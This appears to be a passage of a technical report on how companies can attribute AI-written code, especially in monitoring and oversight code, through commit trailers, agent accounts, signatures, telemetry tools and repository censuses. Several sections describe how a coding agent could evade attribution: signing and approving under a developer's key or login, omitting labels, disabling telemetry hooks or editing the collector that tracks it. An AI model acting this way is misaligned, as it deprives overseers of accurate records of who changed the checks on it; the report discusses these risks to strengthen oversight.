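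Some contributors have a practical reason to squash commits. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a developer posting as csm10495 described using a GitHub agent to fix a bug in the Python programming language. The commits listed both him and Copilot, and the project's automated check for a signed contributor agreement got stuck, apparently because Copilot can't sign one. He noted that he could squash the commits and sign the result as only himself, but he thought this would be odd and asked for advice. Another developer might have squashed them. When every listed author must sign a legal agreement, honestly listing an AI agent becomes an obstacle to merging, so an AI company that wants reliable labels should check whether its own merge rules create the same problem.

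A company can often recover lost labels from the original commits on the pull request's page. It could also prevent the loss by having software collect the trailers from every commit in a pull request and write them at the end of the squashed commit's message, along with the number of lines each original commit changed.

### What a present or missing label proves

Datasets can also miss labels that are still visible. AIDev is a dataset of GitHub pull requests that researchers use to compare agents' work with people's. Horikawa and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, which found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of them, or about 330. The analysis counted only visible identifiers, so it doesn't show how many of the other 6,288 or so included unlabelled AI-written code. It also doesn't show that the 330 were mostly AI-written, since an identifier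 may refer to a small contribution.

A label is therefore reasonable evidence that an AI system took part in a change. Segal and colleagues treat explicit attribution as such evidence, but they call their cases candidates because git's records are self-declared. The evidence is stronger when the tool's rule for adding labels is known. A Claude Code trailer on a commit the agent made itself is more trustworthy than a Copilot trailer from the last week of April 2026. Neither label shows that the AI wrote most of the merged text.

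A missing label is, by itself, very weak evidence that a person wrote the change. The tool's label may have been off by default, a maintainer may have removed it, or a squash merge may have dropped it. An unlabelled commit is good evidence that none of a company's coding agents made it only if the company forces the label on for all of them, stops users and agents from changing the setting, and preserves trailers through each merge. Even then, Lind could have pasted the new lines from a chatbot, and no tool would have added a label to her commit.

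## Agent accounts and signed commits

Anyone who can write a commit message can add or remove a label. Agent accounts and signed commits connect a change to an identity that is harder to fake. An agent account gives a coding agent its own login and permissions on the hosting service. A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. An investigator can use these to find out which account uploaded a change and which key signed it, but still has to work out who wrote the text.

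### What an agent account adds

If Lind's company registers a GitHub account for its coding agent, administrators can let the agent upload branches without letting it merge them, and they can cut off its access without locking out a developer. GitHub can also identify which account uploaded each change, because the agent has to log in.

The author field is much weaker evidence, because git doesn't check it. Lind could put the agent's name there and upload the commit from her own account, so an investigator should look for the upload in the hosting service's logs.

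Many agents have no account, because they run on a developer's computer and commit under the developer's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had the agent's address in the author field.

Even a properly separate agent account doesn't always show who or what wrote a change. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes an agent's credentials, which set out what it may do, from its provenance, which includes the model behind it and who deployed it. The same account may run one model in May and another in September, so the account alone doesn't show which model changed a monitor. The account may also commit human work, for example if Lind writes a new blocking rule and tells the agent to commit the finished file.

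### How git signs and checks a commit

Signing requires a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. Lind keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the private key can produce her signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

When Lind runs `git commit -S`, git first assembles the commit as a short text. For the threshold change, it would look roughly like this:

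```
tree 91d0c4...
parent 3fa27e...
author Maria Lind <maria@example.com> 1789380131 +0000
committer Maria Lind <maria@example.com> 1789380131 +0000

Raise block threshold to reduce false alarms
```

The `tree` line is an identifier that Git computes from every file in the project, including the settings file with the new value of 0.90. The `parent` line identifies the previous commit, and the long numbers are dates in seconds. According to Git's manual, Git passes this text to an external program, which computes the signature with the private key. Git then inserts the signature into the commit under the `gpgsig` header. Because the signature is part of the commit, adding or removing it later changes the commit's identifier.

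To check the signature, a colleague runs `git verify-commit`. Git removes the signature from the commit to recover the text Lind signed, then has the external program check the signature against that text and her public key. If someone had changed 0.90 to 0.95 after she signed, the settings file would have a different identifier, so the `tree` line would differ and the check would fail. The check also fails if someone edits the message, including any trailer in it.

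The colleague still has to know whose key it is. In the manual's example, git reports a good signature from "Eris Discordia" on a commit whose author is "A U Thor" and committer is "C O Mitter". Git accepts the mismatch because it checks only that the signature is mathematically valid. It also prints a warning that nothing indicates the signature belongs to the key's owner.

GitHub checks PGP and SSH signatures, two of the three types it accepts, against public keys that users have added to their accounts. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit gets a "Verified" badge if the check succeeds and "Unverified" if it fails. Unsigned commits normally get no badge, so a missing signature is easy to overlook.

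### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed this exact commit, including its files, parent, names, dates and message. If the company also knows who controls the key, it can connect the commit to a person or an agent. The signature is therefore good evidence that the commit hasn't been tampered with and that it didn't come from an outsider who merely copied Lind's name.

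A commit signature doesn't prove who wrote the text, or that anyone read it before signing. It doesn't prove the dates either, because they come from the computer that made the commit, and signing only makes later changes to them detectable. A signature is also separate from the Linux kernel's `Signed-off-by` line, and a commit can have either without the other.

A commit signed by someone else may list an author who didn't consent to it. If Lind turns on GitHub's optional vigilant mode, GitHub marks a commit "Partially verified" when the agent signs it with its own key but lists her as the author. It also marks unsigned commits in her name "Unverified" instead of leaving them without a badge. This would help her notice an agent using her name, unless the agent also has her key.

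### An agent on a developer's laptop

An agent running on Lind's laptop often has access to her signing key. Suppose she has set git to sign every commit, and she tells the agent to raise the threshold and commit the result. When the agent commits the edit, git fills in her name from its settings and calls the signing program, which finds her private key. She may have already unlocked it earlier. The agent then uploads the branch with her saved login. GitHub lets users sign with the same SSH key they log in with, so one key file on the laptop may be enough for both steps.

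GitHub would show the commit as Lind's, with a "Verified" badge. Her key did sign the commit and her account did upload it, so nothing was forged, but the record would look the same if she had typed the line herself. A company rule requiring signed commits doesn't help, because the agent satisfies it with her key.

The company could make her enter a passphrase or touch a hardware key for every signature. This would stop an unattended agent from signing in her name at night, but it wouldn't distinguish her commits from the agent's during the day, because she would approve the signatures on both.

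Changing only the author name doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent puts its own name in the author field but signs with Lind's key, the signature is still valid and doesn't show whether Lind or the agent made the commit. Shared keys seem to be fairly common. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) searched a very large collection of public code and examined 32,192 cases in which one key had signed under two names that an existing database treated as different people. In 23,156 of them (71.9%), the names and email addresses had nothing in common, and Mockus concludes that two people were sharing a key. Some of these cases may instead involve one person with two unrelated identities, or a developer and an agent on the same machine.

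### What happens to signatures in a merge

A signature covers one exact commit, so it doesn't apply to a rewritten version. Rebasing moves commits onto a newer version of the main code, which gives each one a new parent and usually a new `tree`. The old signature doesn't match the new commit's text, and only someone with the private key can make another. Squashing also discards the original signatures, because it combines the commits into a new one.

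Suppose again that Lind's pull request has five commits, three that the agent signed with its own key and two that she signed with hers. The result depends on which of GitHub's merge buttons her colleague clicks.

| Merge option | What reaches the main branch | Signatures on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | The five original commits and one merge commit | The agent's and Lind's originals, plus GitHub's on the merge |
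| Squash and merge | One new commit | GitHub's only |
| Rebase and merge | Five rewritten commits | None |

GitHub signs commits that people make through its website, including merges, with its own key. When someone chooses "Rebase and merge", GitHub rewrites the commits but doesn't sign them, because it didn't write the originals and doesn't have Lind's private key. GitHub suggests rebasing on one's own computer and pushing the result. Whoever does this can sign the new commits, but if Lind rebases and signs all five, the agent's three will carry her signature too.

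GitHub's signature on a squashed commit shows that GitHub created the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the five original commits had valid signatures. The badge still reads "Verified", so someone who takes it as a sign of human work would wrongly credit this commit to a human if the agent wrote most of it.

Most of the signatures an investigator will see on public code are of this type. Mockus found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, and GitHub's web key had signed commits for 30.4 million author names. Of 62.6 million authors, about half had at least one signed commit, but only 0.74% had signed with what appeared to be a personal key. Companies can require personal keys, so their rates could be far higher.

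An investigator can usually still check the original signatures on the pull request's page. GitHub permanently stores the result of its first successful check of each signature, even if the owner later revokes the key. This preserves the evidence when an employee leaves, but it can mislead the investigator if a key was stolen. If someone stole the agent's key in June and the company revoked it in July, the thief's June commits would still appear as "Verified". GitHub records when it verified each commit, so the investigator can set aside those verified between the theft and the revocation.

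### GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub has published the fullest description of how an agent can have an identity of its own. Its Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub previously called the Copilot coding agent, runs on remote servers. A developer gives it a task and it returns a pull request. Suppose Lind assigns it the complaint about false alarms. The resulting commit would look roughly like this:

```
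Author: Copilot

    Raise block threshold to reduce false alarms

    Co-authored-by: Maria Lind <maria@example.com>
    Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

The agent is the author, and Lind is the co-author because she assigned the task. Claude Code usually does the reverse, listing the developer as author and the agent as co-author. A script that labels every author as the writer and every co-author as a helper would be correct for Copilot's commits but wrong for Claude Code's.

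The last trailer dates from March 2026. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link to the full session record, which a reviewer can open to see why the agent made the change. A squash merge can drop the trailer, as it can any other.

The agent began signing its commits a month later. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), it previously couldn't work in repositories that required signed commits, so a company had to drop that rule to use the agent there. Someone could also imitate the agent by copying its name and address, and neither the fake commits nor the real ones would have had a badge. If a Copilot commit made after April 3 has no badge, that is now a reason to investigate.

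Only people with write access to the repository can assign work to the agent, and it can upload to just one branch, usually a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. It can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own as ready for review. GitHub also prevents the person who asked the agent for a pull request from approving it, so Lind would need a colleague to do that. Without this rule, she could approve a change she had the agent write, and it would appear to have been independently reviewed.

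The scheme works less well for automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes their pull requests and uploaded code to whoever created the automation. If Lind sets one up in January to adjust the monitor's rules every week, a pull request from October may have her name on it even though nobody asked for that change. This makes sense for accountability, and it stops her from approving the automation's work. But someone who counts AI-written changes by pull-request author could count all of the automation's changes as hers.

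GitHub can enforce all this because it runs both the agent and the hosting service. When Lind uses Copilot in Visual Studio Code instead, Copilot works on her computer with her credentials, and its changes carry at most the optional label.

### The audit of 2,778 commits

Researchers usually can't test how many agent commits such identities catch, because nobody knows the true number. A mathematics project is a rare exception. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to translate a long proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof supports MIP\* = RE, a theorem about what a verifier can learn by questioning provers who share quantum entanglement. The researchers report that agents wrote every line of Lean and made every commit, while people set goals, settled discrepancies with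 the published proof and audited the result.

The researchers then searched the project's git history for agents. They took all 2,778 commits up to June 24, 2026, grouped the different spellings of each author's name, and checked the author fields and `Co-Authored-By` trailers.

| What git recorded | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account as author, with an agent trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
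| A person's account as author, with no agent trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

The accounts and trailers together marked 788 commits, or 28.4%, as the work of agents, when the correct figure was 100%. Anyone who checked only the commit authors would have concluded that people made five in every six commits. The researchers explain that early agent sessions ran in the developers' own terminals and inherited the computers' default git credentials. They set up separate agent identities and trailers only later.

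The result shows that a count can be badly wrong even when nobody intends to hide anything. It can't be used to correct counts for other projects, because multiplying a company's marked share by 3.5 would assume that its agents were as poorly configured as these. The figure also combines the early months with the later ones, so it doesn't show how well the marks worked once they were in place. The true total comes from the researchers' own statement, although they were well placed to know it.

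Shared credentials also affected the review record. The project's pull requests contain 790 replies to comments on specific lines of code. People's accounts posted 782 of them, and Lu and colleagues report that automated agents using the developers' logins wrote all 782. For oversight code, this may matter more than who wrote the commits. If an agent can reply from Lind's account, it may also be able to approve a change from that account, and a rule that a person must review every change to a monitor would then not ensure that a person had done so.

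The project also had a safeguard that relied on tags in commit messages. When a check failed, software could send an agent to repair the code. To prevent endless loops, the software stopped doing this after five repair commits in a row. It counted commits with the tag in their subject line and restarted from zero at the first commit without it, so an agent that left out the tag by mistake would have reset the count of its own repairs.

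### What a company has to enforce

The identity on a commit shows whether a person or an agent made it only if neither can use the other's credentials. The most reliable way to keep agents from using a person's credentials is to run them on separate machines or in isolated environments that contain no developer's login or key. If an agent has to work on Lind's laptop, the company can give it a separate user account with its own credentials and keep her key on a device that the agent can't operate. Telling the agent to use its own name is not enough, because it could still use hers.

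The agent's key also needs protection from people. If every developer can read it, any of them can make a commit that appears to come from the agent, and a model could be blamed for weakening a monitor it did not change. A signing service can hold the key and use it only for requests from authenticated agent sessions. Mockus describes another option, gitsign, which replaces permanent keys with short-lived certificates tied to a verified login. A company could issue one for each session, so a stolen certificate would soon be useless.

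SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a published set of requirements for showing where software came from, covers much of the rest. SLSA's *Source* applies these requirements to source code in four levels. At level 2, the hosting service must record, at the time of each change to a protected branch, when the change happened, who made it and which rules were in force. This record is separate from the commit, so it can survive a squash. The standard leaves the record's format open, so a company could use it to list the account and key behind every original commit, along with the agent's model version.

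Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to each change, and the standard defines a trusted person as a human. When Lind uploads her own change, only one colleague has to approve it. When an agent uploads a change under its own account, two people have to review it because the agent doesn't count. GitHub's rule for Copilot is looser. Lind requests the change and a colleague approves it, so two people are involved, but only the colleague has to read the code. Applying the stricter rule everywhere would take a lot of reviewers' time at a company where agents write most of the code, but oversight code is a small part of the total, and a second reader is most useful there.

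The standard also allows a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software libraries, to merge changes without two reviewers, provided that nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A coding agent would have trouble meeting this condition, since anyone who writes its instructions can change what it does. A company that exempts an agent anyway should at least require two reviewers for changes to monitors, filters and their settings.

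Some oversight code controls the review itself, such as the prompt for an AI reviewer. Lu and colleagues loaded the review prompt from the protected main branch, so an agent's submission that weakened the prompt would still be reviewed with the old one. But once the new prompt merges, it applies to every later change, and agents in their project could merge reviewed changes. A company should require a person to approve changes to such files, through an account that no agent can use.

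These rules must stay in force without interruption. Under SLSA, a rule doesn't cover earlier changes, and if an administrator turns it off, its record of continuous enforcement starts over. Suppose Lind's company separates its agents' credentials from its developers' on October 1, then suspends the rule for a week in November to fix an urgent fault. Commits from before October, and from that week, could have come from an agent using a developer's name, so anyone counting the agents' changes should treat the authorship of those commits as unknown.

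## Records kept by the coding tools

Git records a change only when someone commits it. A coding tool handles each edit as the agent makes it, so it can log the agent's lines before Lind edits them. These logs and the records of their sessions are tool telemetry. Other software can match the logs to the text Lind commits and store the result alongside the commit. This gives a line-by-line record of authorship, which suits a definition based on who wrote most of the merged text.

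### How Git AI attributes a line

Git AI is an open-source git extension that keeps such a record for most well-known coding agents. According to the version 1.0 announcement, it began as one developer's attempt to find out how much of his own code was AI-generated. The dashboards in Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines each tool had inserted, but the totals were never close to GitHub's count of the lines he had added.

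Git AI doesn't guess from the text. It relies on hooks, which are commands that a coding tool runs automatically before or after certain events. Suppose Lind asks an agent for a new log filter, a program that selects which agent actions go into the monitor's log. Git AI then works as follows:

1. Just before the agent edits the file, a hook makes a checkpoint, which is a local snapshot of the changes so far. Git AI attributes anything that has changed since the last checkpoint to a human.
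2. The agent writes 40 lines.
3. A second hook makes another checkpoint immediately afterwards. Git AI attributes the difference between the two to the agent and notes the session and the model.
4. Lind deletes 10 of the lines, edits 5 and adds 15 of her own. No agent reports these edits, so Git AI attributes them to her.
5. When she commits the file, Git AI combines the checkpoints, which it has kept in the folder `.git/ai`, into one authorship log and attaches it to the commit.

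The hooks also cover shell commands, so if an agent runs a command that generates a file, Git AI attributes the file to the agent. This matches the convention that a script's one-off output is the agent's text.

The authorship log is a git note, a piece of text that git attaches to a commit without altering the commit itself. For the log filter, it would look roughly like this:

```
monitor/log_filter.py
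  session_1 1-12,18-30
---
(agent, model, human author and a link to the session)
```

The two ranges contain the 25 lines that the agent wrote and Lind did not edit. She wrote or edited the other 20 lines in the file.

These line numbers are correct only for this commit. If a colleague later adds a comment at the top of the file, every line moves down. To find who wrote a line in the current file, Git AI first runs `git blame`, which identifies the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit. It then checks whether that number falls within an agent's range in the commit's note.

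### Rebases, squash merges and copies

Each note belongs to one commit, so Git AI has to rebuild the notes when a rebase or squash replaces that commit. After a rebase, it takes the attributions from the old version of the branch, goes through the new commits in order and matches the text in each to its original writer. It can do this even if Lind reordered or adjusted some lines while resolving a conflict. After a squash, it merges the notes from all the original commits into one. If the agent's three commits and Lind's two become a single commit, the note, unlike a trailer, can still show which lines came from the agent.

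This is harder when a colleague clicks "Squash and merge" on GitHub's website, because GitHub creates the new commit on its own servers, where Lind's copy of Git AI isn't running. Git AI's *Changelog* mentions a command that rebuilds notes for past merges in bulk, so a company can repair the record afterwards, but someone has to set this up. It also reports that several teams found notes missing or wrong after squash merges, rebases and pull requests from forks (separate copies of a project). Git AI's developers fixed those cases and added tests for them.

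Attribution of copied code has improved too. According to older Git AI documentation, AI-written lines lost their attribution when someone pasted them into another file. Version 1.0 preserved it for copies within a project, although a later release removed copy detection from one comparison because it was leaving lines unattributed. Git AI still has a known gap in tracking attribution when files are moved with `git mv`, so a company that reorganises its monitoring code should compare the attributions before and after the move.

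### Cursor's proposed standard

If each coding tool kept records in its own format, a company using four tools would have to reconcile four formats. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common specification for these records. Version 0.1.0, from January 2026, is a request for comments. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks put the specification in the "Assess" category of its technology guide, and Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that want to trace AI-written changes.

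| | Git AI | Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A program that makes and maintains the records | A format for the records |
| How it identifies the writer | Links lines to agent sessions and attributes other edits to people | Labels lines human, AI, mixed or unknown |
| Where the record goes | Git notes, unless the company chooses another store | Left to each tool |
| After a rebase or merge | Rebuilds the notes | Left to each tool |
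| When code moves | Matches the text, with some gaps | Optional fingerprint of each block |

The "unknown" label is an advantage because it lets an Agent Trace record show that the origin of a change is not known. Git AI treats a change as human unless an agent reported it, so a reporting fault can make an agent's change look like human work. The "mixed" label is less useful because it covers both a block in which Lind corrected one word and a block she almost completely rewrote.

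The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. If someone moves a block of 26 lines to another file, the hash stays the same, so a tool can still recognise the block. But if Lind changes one character in the block, the hash changes and the match fails. The specification's examples use MurmurHash, which is designed for speed and does not protect against forgery.

A record can also meet the specification without identifying the commit or the model, because both fields are optional. A company that adopts Agent Trace for its oversight code should require both, since line numbers are of little use if nobody knows which version of the file they refer to.

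### One log filter, counted three ways

The log filter gives quite different results depending on which lines one counts. One can count "accepted lines", which are the lines of AI output that the developer accepted, according to the coding tool; the lines in the merged change, which reach the main codebase; or the merged lines that are still there after 30 days. For the last count, suppose that colleagues have since deleted or rewritten 9 of the agent's untouched lines, 1 of the lines Lind edited and 2 of the lines she added.

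| Count | Agent's lines, untouched | Agent's lines, edited by Lind | Lind's own lines | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted lines | 40 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Cannot be calculated |
| Lines in the merged change | 25 | 5 | 15 | 56% |
| Lines surviving after 30 days | 16 | 4 | 13 | 48% |

The agent's shares in the last column count edited lines as Lind's. If edited lines count as the agent's instead, the shares rise to 67% and 61%. The change is AI-written under both rules, but under the first, five more lines from Lind would have reduced the agent's share to exactly half.

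The lines in the merged change are the right basis for deciding who wrote it. The survival count measures who wrote the code that is running now. If the agent's share of that code falls below half, the original change doesn't become human work, because the replacement lines belong to later changes. Survival is also a poor measure of quality for oversight code. If the filter wrongly discards some actions and nobody notices, all of its lines may survive for years.

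### Why "accepted lines" stopped being informative

Counting accepted lines made sense for autocomplete. The tool suggested a few lines, and the developer read them and pressed a key to accept or reject them, so each acceptance was a decision about those lines.

An agent that edits files on its own skips this step. It writes code, runs the tests, rewrites the parts that fail and shows the developer the result. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026) explains that every line the agent writes along the way automatically counts as accepted. If the developer then discards everything, the counter doesn't go down. In Lind's case, it would show 40 lines whether she merged the filter or deleted it.

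Jonathan Barazany, who is in charge of AI at the payments company Nayax, describes a trial of Claude Code with 30 to 40 engineers. Afterwards he stopped using accepted lines as a measure and instead counted commits with Claude's co-author label, which came to 65%. He believes the true figure was closer to 80%, because some engineers told him when he followed up that they had worked entirely with Claude Code but committed by hand, which left out the label.

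He calls the 65% a minimum, but a label shows only that Claude took part, so the share of AI-written commits could have been lower. The 80% is based on what the engineers remembered. His account explains well why the old counter failed, but neither percentage is strong evidence about other companies.

The name of the "accepted" lines counter can also mislead, because tools define it differently. A sample note in Git AI's documentation records an agent that added eight lines, three of which reached the commit, and counts those three as "accepted". Lind accepted 25 lines by that definition and 40 by the one Barazany criticises.

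### Session logs as evidence

A session log records how the agent came to write the lines. It usually includes the developer's requests, the agent's replies and its tool calls, in order. For Lind's threshold, the log could show whether she asked for 0.90 or only for fewer false alarms, which the settings file doesn't record. There is no similar record of what Lind was thinking as she typed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that such logs make an AI system's work easier to audit than the equivalent human work.

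The log needs a reliable connection to the code. GitHub's Copilot agent puts a link to the log in a commit trailer, while Git AI ties each line to the tool call that produced it. *git-memento* attaches the whole transcript to the commit as a note. The draft standard *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines a record of which code each contributor produced with a record of the conversation behind it.

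A complete log can still omit the decision behind a change. Lind may have settled on 0.90 in a meeting and typed it into the tool, or a colleague may have got the number from another chatbot. The agent's explanation of why it chose a value is weaker evidence than its tool calls, because the explanation is only more text from the model.

### What the telemetry misses

A coding tool leaves no record to match if it keeps no log or has no hook for Git AI to use. Text copied from a tool and pasted into the file, such as a function that Lind takes from a chatbot, also leaves no record to match. Git AI would treat the code in both cases as human work.

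A tool can also stop reporting without warning. Git AI's changelog describes three cases in which Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names or format of their editing commands. Each time, AI edits went untracked until the developers updated Git AI to recognise the change. On a chart, such a fault could look as if engineers had gone back to writing the code themselves.

Some coding agents work on remote servers and never run the hooks. When a commit has no note, Git AI can fall back on a list of known agents' email addresses and usernames. The results are only as reliable as the account records, so anyone using the figures should keep these commits separate from those with line records.

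Reformatting can cause attribution errors because it changes the text without changing what the code does. If Lind runs a program that wraps long lines, one of the agent's lines may become three, and the older version of Git AI could attribute them to her. Windows and Linux also mark the end of a line differently, so a converted file can look as if every line has changed. Git AI now ignores this difference. A company can reduce the remaining errors by formatting both versions of a file the same way before comparing them.

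Most of these faults make the agent's share too low, but the method can also make it too high. If Lind edits the file while the agent is working, her changes may fall between the two checkpoints and count as the agent's. An agent that reformats her old code could also get credit for it.

On codebases with about 1,000 commits an hour, Git AI found that some updates to the shared notes were lost because too many computers were trying to make them. It now offers a separate server for the notes. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents could well need one.

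### Who can read the logs

A session log records what the agent did, but also what Lind asked for, when she was working and perhaps how often she got stuck. An earlier version of Git AI's statistics included the time a developer spent waiting for the AI. Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but not socially acceptable for people. Coding telemetry can't fully separate monitoring the agent from monitoring the person, because the agent is in conversation with a person.

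Transcripts may contain passwords and personal data, so Git AI keeps them outside the repository. In its product for teams, only the person who started a session can read the raw transcript. This protects staff, but an investigator may be able to see that an agent wrote a new blocking rule without being able to see why.

Staff who think their manager is counting their prompts may switch to a tool that keeps no log, which would make the record worse. A company could reasonably limit access by subject, telling its engineers that a small group of reviewers may read any session that edits oversight code and keeping all other sessions private. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some sensitive measurements only with outside auditors or a few government officials, and companies could treat the figures for small teams the same way.

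### The collector is oversight code too

The program that collects this telemetry logs what AI systems do, so it is oversight code too. Agents can change its code, and its own log is poor evidence of whether they did.

Suppose Lind asks an agent to make the collector faster, and the new version skips settings files because there are so many of them. The collector then stops recording agents' changes to thresholds, so the measured AI-written share of oversight code falls even though agents are writing as much of it as before. An ordinary bug like this could have the same result as a deliberate attempt to hide an agent's work.

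AI systems already write code for tools that record AI authorship. Git AI's documentation includes a sample of the tool's line-by-line output for its own source code. The sample credits Claude with several lines in `authorship_log.rs`. This is not improper, but the evidence that Claude wrote only those lines comes from Git AI itself.

Git AI's ownership raises a similar concern. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to work on Codex, and Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI. The tool measures both Codex and competing agents, so OpenAI has an interest in the results. Outsiders can inspect the published code, which is a useful safeguard if someone does so and companies run the same version.

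The records need protection as well as the program. Anyone with access to the repository can usually edit a note, or remove it with a command described in Arch Linux's *git-notes* manual page. The signature on a commit doesn't cover the note. An alternative, agentdiff, signs each attribution record separately. This would reveal later tampering, but it has the same weakness as a signed commit if an agent can use the key.

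A better arrangement is to send each record immediately to a server that keeps every version and doesn't let developers or coding agents delete any. Git AI has to rewrite its notes after a rebase, so a ban on changes would break it, but the server can store the old note next to the new one.

The company also has to check that the collector is running as intended. Its hooks are partly in settings on each developer's computer, outside the repository, so an agent could disable one without creating a commit. Software that the agent can't control should regularly compare the installed program and its settings with an approved copy. After every update to a coding tool, someone should have the tool write a known number of lines in a test file and check that the collector counts them all. Git AI's developers test it with random sequences of rebases and other operations, but those tests might not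 reveal that Cursor had renamed an editing command.

Records from other systems can expose gaps that these tests miss. An AI provider's servers log each agent's requests, whatever happens on the laptop. If those logs show an agent working for two hours in the monitor's folder, and that day's notes attribute every new line to Lind, an investigator should read the session.

For changes to the collector itself, the company should rely on agent accounts, upload logs and human review, and ignore the collector's own attributions. These checks also depend on software, which a coding agent could have written too. But a program that compares two lists of files can be short enough for a person to read in full, and it can run on a machine that no coding agent can access.

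## Pasted AI output and attempts to detect it from the text

A coding tool can log its own edits, but not code that a developer copies from a chatbot in a web browser and pastes into a file. This is unmarked AI code, meaning AI-written code that enters the codebase with no recorded attribution. Trailers, agent accounts and tool telemetry don't identify it, so an investigator has to look for indirect traces or try to judge from the text whether AI wrote it.

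### From a chat window to a commit

Suppose Lind needs a function that removes passwords from agents' transcripts before the log pipeline stores them. She describes the problem to a chatbot, copies the 30 lines it returns into the pipeline's code, renames two variables and commits the file. Each step loses some of the evidence that an AI wrote the function.

| Step | What still exists | What is lost |
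|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Her request, the answer, the model and the time, on the provider's servers | Nothing yet |
| Clipboard | The text of the answer | The request, the model and the link to the conversation |
| File in the editor | The 30 lines, among Lind's own | The edges of the pasted block, unless the editor logs pastes |
| Commit | The final lines, Lind's name and her message | The original variable names and the moment of the paste |

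The provider may keep the conversation for years, but nothing links it to the code. *Codetations* (2025), which describes a tool for attaching notes to programs, says the chat behind a piece of code typically stays outside the codebase. According to *RECAP* (2026), chat logs and code histories share no identifiers, and a single commit may combine hours of work and dozens of prompts.

Someone who has both the chat and the code can compare their text. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared by link. The researchers searched the developers' code for ChatGPT's lines and assumed that every exact match was a paste. This method would miss every line where Lind renamed a variable, and it could match a common line such as `return None` to an unrelated conversation. Her company also can't search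 chats on her personal account.

Asking Lind may not help much either. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling AI-generated code from code they had written themselves, and one wanted a tool to mark which sections were which. If an investigator asks Lind about the function six months later, she may answer honestly but incorrectly.

Unmarked code also comes from autocomplete and some agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026), also by Robbes and colleagues, notes that autocomplete inside an editor leaves no explicit traces. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains an index of coding agents' activity on GitHub, lists 12 of 34 agents as impossible to count because they work under the developer's identity and leave no public signal that Amplifying can detect.

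### Convenience and concealment

Most people who paste AI output are probably not hiding anything. Lind may already have had the chatbot open, or the company's coding agent may not have access to the log pipeline. The engineers at Nayax who worked entirely in Claude Code but committed by hand also left out the label, apparently out of habit.

Concealment usually takes some effort. A developer might delete a trailer, rewrite the comments, or tell the agent to keep its commit messages short and plain. They might do this because the company has banned the tool, or because AI-written changes to a monitor need a second reviewer and they are in a hurry. An agent could also hide its own work by committing under Lind's name and leaving out the label, which is the most worrying case for oversight code.

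Git can record the same commit in all of these cases, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a tool log that shows someone deleting the label, or a signed statement that a provider's records contradict. Motive doesn't change the share of code that is AI-written, but it does affect which remedy will work. Making labels easier to add should lead people to label much of the code they left unmarked for convenience, but very little of what they meant to hide. Strict rules can backfire, because people have more reason to omit an honest label if it creates more work for them.

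### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus made the broadest search so far for traces of coding agents. They searched three snapshots of a collection of more than 180 million git repositories, taken in December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and sorted the traces into four types. The examples in the table come from the earliest snapshot.

| Type | Trace | Example | What they found |
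|---|---|---|---|
| A | One central account for the agent | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| B | A signature in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| C | A tag that developers add to their own author names | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| D | Configuration files, with few or no marked commits | GitHub Copilot | Files in 92,276 projects, but traces in under 0.5% of commits |

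They report that a search for bot accounts undercounts Claude Code commits by a factor of 30. The October 2025 snapshot contains 850,157 Claude Code commits, 30.2 times the 28,154 that have the agent's address in the author field. In the April 2026 snapshot, the factor was 25.

The figure applies only to Claude Code, which usually appears as a co-author. The paper's summary overgeneralizes by extending the factor to all estimates from single signals. For example, Copilot's cloud agent has its own account, and the researchers found 1,127,201 of its commits. The larger Claude Code total also contains some errors. When the researchers checked 80 message matches by hand, for several agents in the same snapshot, 75% were correct. If the same rate held for Claude Code, the factor would be about 23. However, the researchers call their total a lower bound because other signals could reveal more commits.

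The search also has to cover pull requests, not only commits. A separate dataset of pull requests contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but the census found only 843 Codex commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to squash merges that removed the agent's name. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with just 5,137 pull requests in that dataset.

None of this measures unmarked AI code. Nearly all the Claude Code commits that the account search missed had a label in the message, so the factor of 30 compares two kinds of record. Configuration files come closest to revealing unmarked work. The researchers found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, and 13,407 of these (63.6%) also had at least one commit marked as Claude's. In the other 7,671, Claude may have written a lot of unlabeled code or none. A function pasted from a chatbot may not leave even a configuration file.

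### Precision, recall and ROC AUC

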